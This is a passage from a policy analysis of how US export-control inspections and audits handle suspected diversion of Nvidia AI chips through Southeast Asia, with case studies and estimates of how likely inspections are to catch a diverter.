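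The 2020 auditors also found 27 checks that had results but no final rating, including two opened in fiscal 2012. Delays like these could make BIS lose the chance to pursue a case, because the government generally had five years to bring one.

Another 2020 finding is directly relevant to catch-all controls. BIS screened the parties to license applications against its restricted-party lists, but it did not routinely screen the parties to unlicensed exports. When the auditors compared names and countries, they found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS reviewed 40 and took no further action on 39 because the addresses were different. Many of these were probably different companies with similar names, but a listed company could also use a new address to avoid detection, and comparing addresses can't distinguish between these cases.

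BIS agreed in 2020 to write standard procedures. In the May 2026 audit, the inspector general found that the resulting guides covered how to enter data but gave specialists too little help in finding high-risk shipments.

The June 2026 audit examined 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024. Of these, 99 were still open. BIS had never conducted 23 of them, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure, and 38 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to start investigations after five checks and failed to put Chinese parties on the watch list after 13.

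Managers learned of the overdue checks only from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each record to see whether a check is late. BIS had still closed about 85 percent of the 642 verifications, though the audit doesn't establish whether the ratings in those cases were correct.

### BIS's response

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit, including those on written procedures, training and better supervision of follow-up. It rejected a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would encourage officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan.

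BIS accepted both of the June audit's recommendations but objected to the finding that it had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls on China. It argued that the auditors had examined only one part of its enforcement work, which is a reasonable objection, since BIS also has investigators, licensing officers and other sources of information. It also blamed weaknesses on the previous administration, but that doesn't explain why similar problems appear in an audit of fiscal 2015 to 2017.

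BIS also argued that the checks themselves worked, because almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus had ended in a non-favorable rating. The inspector general's summary of the letter calls these outcomes "unfavorable", which is misleading because only 5.6 percent of the checks were unfavorable. Another 13.9 percent were unverified, meaning that the officer could not complete the check.

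### Why the ratings don't give a diversion rate

BIS targeted these checks at cases that looked risky, as Britain does with many of its company inspections. The share of bad results therefore depends on how well BIS chose its targets, and neither 5.6 percent nor 20 percent can be used as an estimate of the share of American exports that buyers divert.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 foreign buyers, or 2 percent, divert their goods. Specialists with good intelligence might visit 50 buyers and find ten of the diverters, so 20 percent of their visits would uncover a problem. If they picked 50 buyers at random, they would expect to find one. The true rate is 2 percent in both cases. A low share of bad results could mean that diversion is rare, that the specialists are looking in the wrong places, or that they are easy to fool.

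The share of checks with unfavorable results rose from about 1 percent in fiscal 2022 to 7 percent in fiscal 2023. Smuggling may have increased as the new controls on Russia took hold, but BIS may also have become better at finding it. The unverified share fell from 17 to 13 percent over the same period, so officers may have reached conclusions in cases they would earlier have left unresolved.

The ratings also group different situations together. An unfavorable pre-license check can't mean that the goods in the application were diverted, because they haven't shipped. An unverified rating might reflect a diversion or only a missing invoice. BIS officers did find many buyers they could not vouch for, as the 20 percent figure shows. But to show that its targeting was better than chance, BIS would need to compare these results with those from visits to randomly chosen buyers.

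### From Russia to AI chips

The audit findings on paperwork and follow-up probably apply to AI chips too. A check on a server goes through the same case system and needs the same final approval as a check on a drone component, and if the supervisor never sees the photographs, the review is weaker in either case. The June audit also found similar failures in China.

The ratings apply much less well to AI servers. Many of the goods that Russia seeks are small electronic parts, which a distributor can split among dozens of customers and a factory can build into a weapon. An AI server is large, carries serial numbers and has to stay in a building with enough power and cooling, so an officer should find it easier to tell that servers are missing than to trace a box of transistors. But a Chinese company can benefit from a server in Malaysia without moving it, while a Russian missile factory needs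 the transistor itself.

The dates also limit the comparison. Fiscal 2023 ended on September 30, 2023, before the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of AI chips outside China took effect that November. None of the checks in the May audit could have tested compliance with that requirement or with the November 2026 rule on data centers. The June audit extends to September 2024, but the public version conceals which goods were involved in the 23 checks that BIS never made, so readers can't tell whether those goods included AI chips.

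### What an officer can see in a data center

Suppose an officer visits a data center in Johor that bought 200 AI servers. The officer can count them, compare their serial numbers with the invoice, and check that they are running. If 60 are missing and the operator can't explain where they went, the officer has strong evidence of diversion. If all 200 are there, the officer knows that the operator had them that day.

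The count's reliability depends on the officer's method. Because the operator knew the date, it might have brought servers back from another site or borrowed some that look the same. This is harder to do if the officer reads every serial number instead of counting racks, although an operator could put false labels on other machines. Reading the chips' identifiers through software would be a stronger test, but the officer would need access to the operator's systems and the skill to recognize a faked result.

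The officer cannot tell who is using the servers by looking at them. They look and sound the same whether a customer logs in from Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur. If these are eight-chip H100 servers, a restricted company would need only 95 of them to pass the November 2026 threshold. To find out whether a restricted company was using that many, the officer would need the rental contracts, the customer accounts and reliable information about who owns each customer.

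The officer may be able to ask for some of these records. BIS now treats a new rental that takes a data center over the threshold as a transfer of the chips, so it could argue that the rental contract is a record of a regulated transaction. The operator could reply that its other contracts are not records of regulated transactions, but the officer could not confirm that the total was below the threshold without seeing those too.

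Finding out what the servers compute is even harder. Power use might show that they are busy, but not what they are being used for. An inspector would learn more from workload logs if the operator had kept them and not altered them, though a customer could give a training run a harmless name.

These limits make a favorable rating weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose, as an invented example, that BIS visits 100 buyers and ten are breaking the rules. Five have sold their servers to someone else, and the visits expose four of them. The other five still have all their servers but rent them to restricted companies, and the visits expose none. If every honest buyer passes, BIS will give 96 favorable ratings, six of them to violators. A favorable rating would lower the chance that a buyer is breaking the rules only from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If all ten violators had sold their servers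 and the visits had caught eight, the remaining chance would be about 2 percent. The same visit is therefore much better evidence against resale than against remote access.

The timing of the visit also matters. If a data center uses its servers for five years and BIS visits in the third month, the visit covers at most the first 5 percent of that time, and the operator can sign a restricted customer the following week. A visit in the fourth year would show whether the servers had stayed for most of their working life, but if they had disappeared in the first month, investigators would be starting three years late.

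## What did inspections find in the known cases of AI chip diversion?

Several companies in Southeast Asia have been suspected of passing restricted AI chips to China. Officials and suppliers inspected some of them and saw suspicious signs, but did not establish where the chips went. The clearest evidence that a restricted server reached China is a serial number that reporters found in a loan document. Most of the accusations have not yet been tested in court.

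### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, mostly from data centers in Malaysia. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia less than three years after its founding. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion up to November 2025. More than half of this hardware came from the Blackwell line, which requires a US license to ship to China. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips there anyway, which the company denies.

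According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarizes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring of possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

BIS officials may have visited a Malaysian site by then. Tom's Hardware reports that in late 2024 they found Nvidia servers that should have been running but were still sealed in shipping crates. Summaries of the joint statement don't mention this visit, so the evidence for it is press reporting. Crated servers are a warning sign, but an honest operator might also store servers while it waits for power or cooling. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to record the serial numbers and return a few months later to see whether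 the same machines were running.

On June 24, 2025, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder and former head, was present, and Singaporean police interviewed her the same day. The check seems to have taken place in Singapore, although the company kept most of its servers in Malaysia. If so, the officials could read documents and question managers but couldn't count the servers in Malaysia. Neither government has announced a result. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation but has not announced charges against Megaspeed.

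### Nvidia's own visits

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. It sent staff to Megaspeed's sites several times that year, and its account of what they found has changed. In mid-November, it said its visits had confirmed the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. In October 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that Nvidia had "counted every one," according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*.

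Malaysiakini's *Nvidia* reports that Huang then testified under oath to a Senate committee that Nvidia's team had found no evidence of diversion. He also said that some chips were still in boxes and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them, so Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales. His testimony is consistent with a complete count only if Nvidia's staff later saw inside those boxes.

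Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers, according to Cryptopolitan. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips imported, more than 68,000 Blackwells had arrived. An Nvidia official said the teams had also inspected warehouses, but declined to say whether the stock there made up the difference.

The power supply at Megaspeed's largest site gives a rough check on these figures. The site's operator, Bridge Data Centres, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, that could run at most about 6,700 servers, or 54,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. Blackwell chips need more power each, so the site could have run fewer of them. At least 60 percent of the 136,000 chips must therefore have been at other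 sites, in storage, or outside the company's hands. An inspector who visited only the largest site could not have accounted for most of the chips. The calculation doesn't show that any were missing, because Megaspeed had other sites.

Even a complete count would soon have been out of date. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another cloud provider, Zenlayer, had replaced Megaspeed in all 68.4 megawatts. Nvidia had seen large numbers of servers there the previous fall. Where those servers went afterward is not publicly known.

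The no-sell list doesn't seem to have cut off Megaspeed's supply completely either. A shipment of Nvidia hardware reached its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, on November 18, 2025, five months after the listing, according to a trade database cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Megaspeed may have ordered it earlier or bought it from another supplier. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so its refusal to sell works only if they also refuse.

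### What Malaysia's visits did not establish

Megaspeed said in its defense that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months, and that the inspections had confirmed there was no evidence of violations. NDTV Profit quotes the company's statement in *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*.

The Malaysian ministry rejected this interpretation on November 13, 2026. It said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that it had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant as part of its regular monitoring of the sector. It had only just begun working with customs officials to find out whether the chips had left the country. An official who sees servers running in a data center has no reason to suspect re-export, but hasn't compared those servers with the import records. A superficial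 visit can do some harm, because the company can present it to customers and lenders as evidence that it has been cleared.

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. BIS can make this judgment about future risk without proving a past violation. The listing came 17 months after the on-site check and, according to MeriTalk, about a week after Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The delay might mean that the check found little, or that the agencies didn't want to disturb a criminal investigation.

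### Questions that counting servers would not settle

Even if all 136,000 chips are in Malaysia or Indonesia, Megaspeed could still have broken the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers. Its original parent was 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia says Megaspeed now has no Chinese shareholders, but investigators would need to know when 7Road gave up control and whether anyone in China kept informal control.

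Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of $13.3 billion in chip deals, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. One entry is a $1.52 billion order of 440 Blackwell systems for Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The order was part of an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex would have used machines that stayed in Megaspeed's data centers.

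BIS and the industry disagree about whether such rentals needed a license before November 2026. The records don't show who ultimately used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China. Alibaba says that Apex, which is also on the Entity List, never diverted chips.

### The rack in Shanghai

Reporters found a Blackwell rack in Shanghai, and inspectors played no known part in the discovery. The rack is a GB300 NVL72, which contains 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Bloomberg's account of the discovery appears in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

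A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and documents filed with Chinese regulators in November 2026 gave its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan. According to the filings, the rack was at a data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it there.

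Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. On November 30, three days after Bloomberg's report, it said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* adds that Gigabyte requires its customers to give written assurances against diversion and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. Gigabyte said neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. It has not named the buyer or said whether Megaspeed was a customer.

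The loan filing is better evidence than an end-use statement because the borrower had little reason to lie about the serial number, which tells the lender which machine it can seize if the borrower defaults. A dishonest borrower could still pledge a rack that it didn't have, and no inspector has publicly confirmed seeing this one in Shanghai. But Gigabyte's sales records show that the rack exists and went to Malaysia, so a borrower who didn't have it would still have needed its serial number.

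If the filings are right, the rack reached China despite the signed assurance, but the assurance gives Gigabyte grounds to stop supplying the customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* describes the rack as a sample unit and reports that Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation. It is still unknown whether the customer lied or sold the rack to someone who did.

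Bloomberg also found trade records showing that in May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan, a company at the same site, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis," but the product code was for computing servers and the price was $264,108 per unit, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. The mismatch is a strong reason to investigate but not proof, because nobody has published a serial number or a photograph of the contents. Kezhan also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the site but gave no serial numbers, so reporters could not trace them to a buyer as they had traced the rack.

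### Super Micro and the Singapore cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the California server maker Super Micro. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. According to Fortune (2026), Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not named Super Micro or any of its other executives in the case.

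In December 2024 The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. If the allegations are true, an audit by the seller would have been weak because Liaw was a business development executive and a board member. An auditor who answers to the sales side of a company will struggle to expose a customer that a senior executive is protecting.

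Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. Police raided 22 locations on February 26, 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which then shipped them to Malaysia. One of the men allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The other two allegedly claimed in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorized end users.

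In July 2026 Singapore also charged four companies in the case, including three from the Aperia group. Aperia officers allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus from November 2023 to February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user (Mohan, 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*).

In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive of two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors say the servers contained restricted Nvidia hardware and that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The case now involves five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*,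 and Shi is due in court again in January 2027. Singapore has not established that the servers reached China.

In these charges, the server makers are the victims. If prosecutors in Singapore show that the lies were convincing, it will be harder for BIS to argue that Dell, Super Micro and Asus had "knowledge" of where the servers were going, which the catch-all duty depends on.

### What Singaporean inspectors can act on

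Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but its police can act when someone breaks Singaporean law. AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* reports that the law minister said a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offense there. The first three defendants face up to 20 years in prison. A company that told its supplier the truth and then sent chips to China would be harder to charge.

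To prove that a buyer lied to its supplier, investigators need to know both what the buyer said and what it planned to do with the servers. Much of this evidence is abroad. The servers in the Megaspeed investigation passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, and Singapore's police are trying to find out whether they continued elsewhere. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Super Micro had offered "limited cooperation." The police had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with the company since September 2025, but had received little.

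In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations for which they were investigating Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role in the company. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue.

### Can Malaysia punish re-export?

News reports disagree about whether Malaysian law restricts re-exports of AI chips. In its report on the Gigabyte rack, The Rakyat Post wrote that the government had admitted it lacked specific laws to stop chips from being physically re-exported. But the trade ministry says that anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit since July 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different dates and different kinds of conduct.

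| Conduct | Before July 2025 | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI chips into Malaysia | No permit | No permit |
| Sending high-performance American AI chips out | No permit | Permit required under the Strategic Trade Act |
| Giving customs false information about them | Offense under the Customs Act | Offense under the Customs Act |
| Renting their computing power to foreign customers | No duty to name the end users | No duty to name the end users |

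In June 2025 the ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). The permit rule followed a few weeks later. Malaysia can therefore take action over exports made without a permit after the rule took effect. For earlier exports, it would need another offense, such as a false customs declaration.

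The $11 million shipment to Shanghai left in May 2025, before the permit rule. Malaysian officials might still have a case over the description "storage chassis" if the shipment contained AI servers and the same words were on the Malaysian declaration. Gigabyte shipped its rack in late 2025, so anyone who sent it from Malaysia to China afterward would have needed a permit.

The claim that Malaysia lacks specific laws is more accurate when applied to tracking the chips. Without an import permit, the ministry has no license file showing which chips a company brought in, although customs should have an import declaration. Data centers also don't have to reveal their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The trade minister said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and re-exported them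 without ever using them. According to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*, the government is drafting a law that would make operators report how many chips they import. Without that figure, inspectors can't easily tell whether a half-empty room is missing chips.

Each government also sees only part of the route. American investigators can demand the supplier's records, Singapore can examine what the buyer said, and Malaysia can check what crossed its border. Singapore's law minister said in 2025 that his country had "no visibility beyond our borders." More than a year later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the United States had not given Singapore all the information it had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

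### Indosat and INF Tech

In one widely reported case, an inspector might have found nothing wrong. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* summarizes the Journal's reporting from November 2025. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for around $100 million. Indosat bought them after securing INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up, as a client. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

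The racks more likely stayed in Indonesia, with INF Tech using them remotely, than went to China. PC Gamer says they went to China, but it also reports that export control lawyers considered the arrangement legal. These claims conflict, since Blackwell chips have always needed a license for China. INF Tech says it complies with American export controls and does no military research. Indosat's chief executive said Chinese customers go through the same regulatory process as American ones.

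If the lawyers are right, more diligence would not have uncovered a violation. Aivres would not have needed a license even if it had learned the Chinese client's name, visited the data center and read the rental contract. An inspector would have found all 32 racks at the stated address, belonging to the stated buyer.

Under its later interpretation, BIS could argue that its 2023 rule had required a license all along if INF Tech was the exclusive or primary user of the chips. The November 2026 rule leaves less room for argument. Counting each chip at the B200's rating of 36,000 TPP, the 32 racks provide about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold for data centers that serve Chinese-owned companies. An arrangement that passed an inspection in 2025 could therefore fail one in 2026 even if the facts had not changed.

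### Where the evidence came from

As far as is publicly known, none of these five cases began with an on-site inspection.

| Case | How it came to light | Strongest public evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Commerce's monitoring | Gap between imports and the chips seen on visits | On the Entity List; no charges announced |
| Rack in Shanghai | Journalists | Serial number in a loan filing, matched to Gigabyte's records | Buyer not publicly named; no charges announced |
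| Super Micro | Federal prosecutors | Allegations in the indictment | Not-guilty plea |
| Singapore servers | Anonymous informant | Alleged false statements to suppliers | Charges pending |
| Indosat and INF Tech | Journalists | Accounts of the sale and rental deal | No established violation |

Journalists uncovered two of the cases, prosecutors one, an informant one, and officials one through monitoring. Records supplied the most specific evidence of a chip's location. The serial number appeared in both a Chinese loan filing and a Taiwanese company's sales records, and it took both documents to show that a rack sold in Malaysia had ended up in Shanghai.

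Visits contributed most in the Megaspeed case. The crates and the small number of installed Blackwells gave investigators specific questions to ask, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because the company seemed reluctant to open boxes. But a few thousand working chips looked suspicious only because customs records showed how many had arrived.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These comparisons can't show how well each method works in general. Journalists publish almost everything they find, while the government discloses far fewer of its discoveries because export investigations are normally confidential. If inspectors discovered 20 diversions and announced two, while journalists discovered five and published all of them, the public record would contain more than twice as many discoveries by journalists, even though inspectors had found four times as many.

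The Commerce and Justice Departments have counted 17 defendants in six separate chip smuggling investigations, but they released that count in a statement about another case. They might not have described the Megaspeed investigation without intense press coverage of the company in November 2026. Inspections may also deter some buyers from diverting chips, which would leave no case to report.

The known cases also overrepresent smugglers who left traces. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack as collateral for a loan and recorded its serial number in the filing. A buyer that paid cash would have left no such filing, and one that pledged the rack without a serial number would have been harder to trace. Reporters also had a reason to read these filings, because the site had ties to Megaspeed, which they were already investigating. A similar data center without those ties might have attracted no attention.

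Trade-record analysis and prosecutions also uncover operations of different sizes. C4ADS (2026), a research group that analyzes trade records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of roughly $270,000 each. Prosecutors value the scheme in the Super Micro case at almost 190 times that total. Someone who relied on only one of these sources would picture either many small traders or one huge conspiracy.

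The smuggling routes in the known cases may be just as unrepresentative. The best-known cases run through Singapore and Malaysia, where officials and reporters are now looking. But federal investigators allege that a Texas businessman took part in a smuggling scheme that operated directly from the United States for eight months from October 2024. The Wire China quotes the AI policy analyst Lennart Heim, who pointed out that American law enforcement is much more active than its counterparts in Southeast Asia and asked how many more such schemes there were. The known cases include only schemes that somebody discovered and made public, so we can't tell from them how many others there were.

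## How does inspection capacity compare with the scope of the duty?

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 of them before deciding on a license and 1,786 after shipment. Export control officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the checks. The annual report doesn't break the checks down by product, so it doesn't show how many involved AI chips. According to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips on November 20, 2026. That evaluation may eventually provide the number.

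### Staff, money and officers abroad

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for all of BIS | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement staff abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The figures in the last column may never materialize. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, but BIS received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*.

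The other columns count positions, including vacant ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, found about 9 percent of BIS's positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. Since then, BIS's head count has fallen by 101 people, or 19 percent, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. BIS has been hiring enforcement staff in 2026 but hasn't said how many have started work. RedState reports that about a dozen special agents are stationed overseas, about half the 25 officials in BIS's budget figures. The 25 may include analysts or unfilled posts.

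The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that three or four agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead of investigating. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. There are fewer than 200 agents, so the assignments took up about 2 percent of them and probably matter less than the vacancies.

Earlier budget increases went largely to other work. GAO found that BIS's funding grew by 52 percent after inflation between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and that its positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that looks for foreign threats in American technology supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. This helps explain why *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the budget for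 core export control work as essentially flat since 2010.

In December 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries, and Singapore was their only post in Southeast Asia. In countries that no officer covered, BIS relied on pairs of agents who flew in from the United States and made 25 to 30 visits in a week. It could send them to any one country only every two or three years.

At that pace, a team makes five or six visits a day. Such short visits may be enough to find out whether a small distributor has an office and a stockroom, but reading the serial numbers in a hall with a thousand servers would take much longer. A week of data center visits would produce far fewer than 25 checks, unless the agents only counted racks.

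Checks can lag far behind trade, as the Russian case shows. The Senate staff found that four large American chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks in Armenia related to Russian diversion and none in neighboring Georgia, where exports had also jumped.

A check that finds something suspicious adds to the workload of BIS agents, who already have an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the bureau's 2026 budget submission. The Commerce Department OIG found that BIS had opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and had closed only seven by the time of the audit. A case normally takes four or five years to investigate and close, by which time an AI server may be near the end of its useful life.

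BIS also has little capacity to review exporters' compliance programs. According to the Senate staff, it reviewed the programs of only four semiconductor-related companies from fiscal 2022 to May 2024. These reviews are voluntary, so the number may be low partly because few companies asked for one.

### What the checks are supposed to cover

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and made roughly one pre-license check for every 565. It reviewed the other applications on paper, often along with the Defense, Energy and State Departments.

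A sale that the exporter judges to need no license gets neither the visit nor the paper review, because both depend on an application.

BIS chooses some unlicensed exports for checks after shipment. But it has to pick them out of millions of shipping records a year, and an honest sale to Osaka looks the same in those records as a dishonest one.

Until November 2026 the control list required licenses for AI chips going to only about 40 countries, and BIS has since added five more, according to Legal 500. Elsewhere, whether a sale needs a license depends on what the exporter knows. The duty also applies to companies that never export from the United States, such as a Japanese reseller or a data center that signs a new Chinese customer.

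There doesn't seem to be a public count of the foreign data centers and resellers that hold listed AI chips, but the number of chips is large. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000, enough to fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. That is more than nine servers for every end-use check BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025.

This comparison overstates the problem, because one visit can cover thousands of chips. The largest site Megaspeed used had enough power for up to 54,000. To check whether the hardware is still in place, an inspectorate should therefore measure its workload in buildings, which are far fewer than chips or shipments. To also learn who uses the hardware, it has to count the tenants in each building and those tenants' owners and clients.

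### "Less than 1 percent"

In its May 2026 audit, the inspector general found that BIS performs end-use checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported each year, and concluded that such low coverage gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. The share must be much smaller than 1 percent. Exporters file millions of shipping records a year, according to the audit, and 1,840 checks would cover only 0.18 percent of one million.

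BIS objected that total exports were the wrong comparison. It argued that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction, that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk, and that not every export was a concern in relation to Russia. It also pointed to its resources. During the period the auditors examined, it had 11 officers and one analyst in ten locations, three of which opened only in 2022, and two more agents who traveled from the United States.

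The inspector general replied that these limits made it more important to work out how many shipments to check and which ones. It added that Congress had recently funded more officers.

BIS is right that nobody needs to inspect soybeans, and a program that checked 0.1 percent of all exports could in principle cover every dangerous one. But BIS didn't propose a better comparison, such as the share of high-risk shipments that it checks. Its argument also fits control lists better than catch-all controls. The weapons catch-all can apply even to a pump, so officials can't rule out goods just because they're unlisted. The problem is smaller for the AI chip duties, which cover only a few product lines. BIS could compare its checks with the number of foreign buyers of those products, which it could estimate from export records it has access to.

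### The chance of visiting a diverter

Even without knowing the real numbers, it is possible to work out what a given number of visits could achieve. Suppose that N foreign data centers hold AI chips, that r of them divert chips, and that officials visit n sites chosen at random. They can choose the n sites in C(N, n) ways, and C(N − r, n) of those choices include no diverter. The chance that they visit at least one diverter is therefore

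1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n).

If ten of 500 sites are diverters and an agency visits 50 sites at random, the chance that it visits at least one diverter is 1 − C(490, 50) / C(500, 50), or about 65 percent. The agency could truthfully tell Congress that it will probably visit a diverter this year. But each diverter has only a 50 in 500, or 10 percent, chance of a visit, and on average nine of the ten see no inspector.

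Officials will also miss some violations when they visit. If each visit to a diverter has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of catching at least one diverter falls to about 40 percent, and each diverter's chance of being caught falls to 5 percent.

Good targeting makes inspectors much more likely to visit diverters. Suppose intelligence and trade records let officials narrow the 500 sites to a shortlist of 100 that includes eight of the ten diverters. If they choose their 50 visits at random from that list, each of those eight has a 50 percent chance of a visit, and the other two have no chance.

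| How officials choose sites | Share of violations a visit exposes | Chance of catching at least one diverter | Risk to the average diverter | Diverters caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | All | 65% | 10% | 1 |
| At random | Half | 40% | 5% | 0.5 |
| From the shortlist | All | 99.7% | 40% | 4 |
| From the shortlist | Half | 90% | 20% | 2 |

In this example, officials who visited sites at random would need 200 visits, four times as many as with the shortlist, to put the average diverter at a 40 percent risk. But a smuggler who learns what puts a company on the shortlist can try to stay off it, for example by buying an older company instead of registering a new one. Some random visits are therefore useful, although they catch fewer diverters per trip.

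Repeated visits help too, but only against some violations. If officials visit 50 random sites every year, the chance that they visit a given site at least once in five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If the operator sold its servers in the first year, a visit in any later year could reveal that they are gone. If it rents them to a restricted company through an intermediary, even five visits might miss the violation, because counting servers doesn't reveal who uses them.

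### When does diversion stop paying?

A low risk of being caught can still deter companies if the penalty is large enough. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction. AI servers can cost more than $250,000 each, so the maximum for them is usually twice the transaction value.

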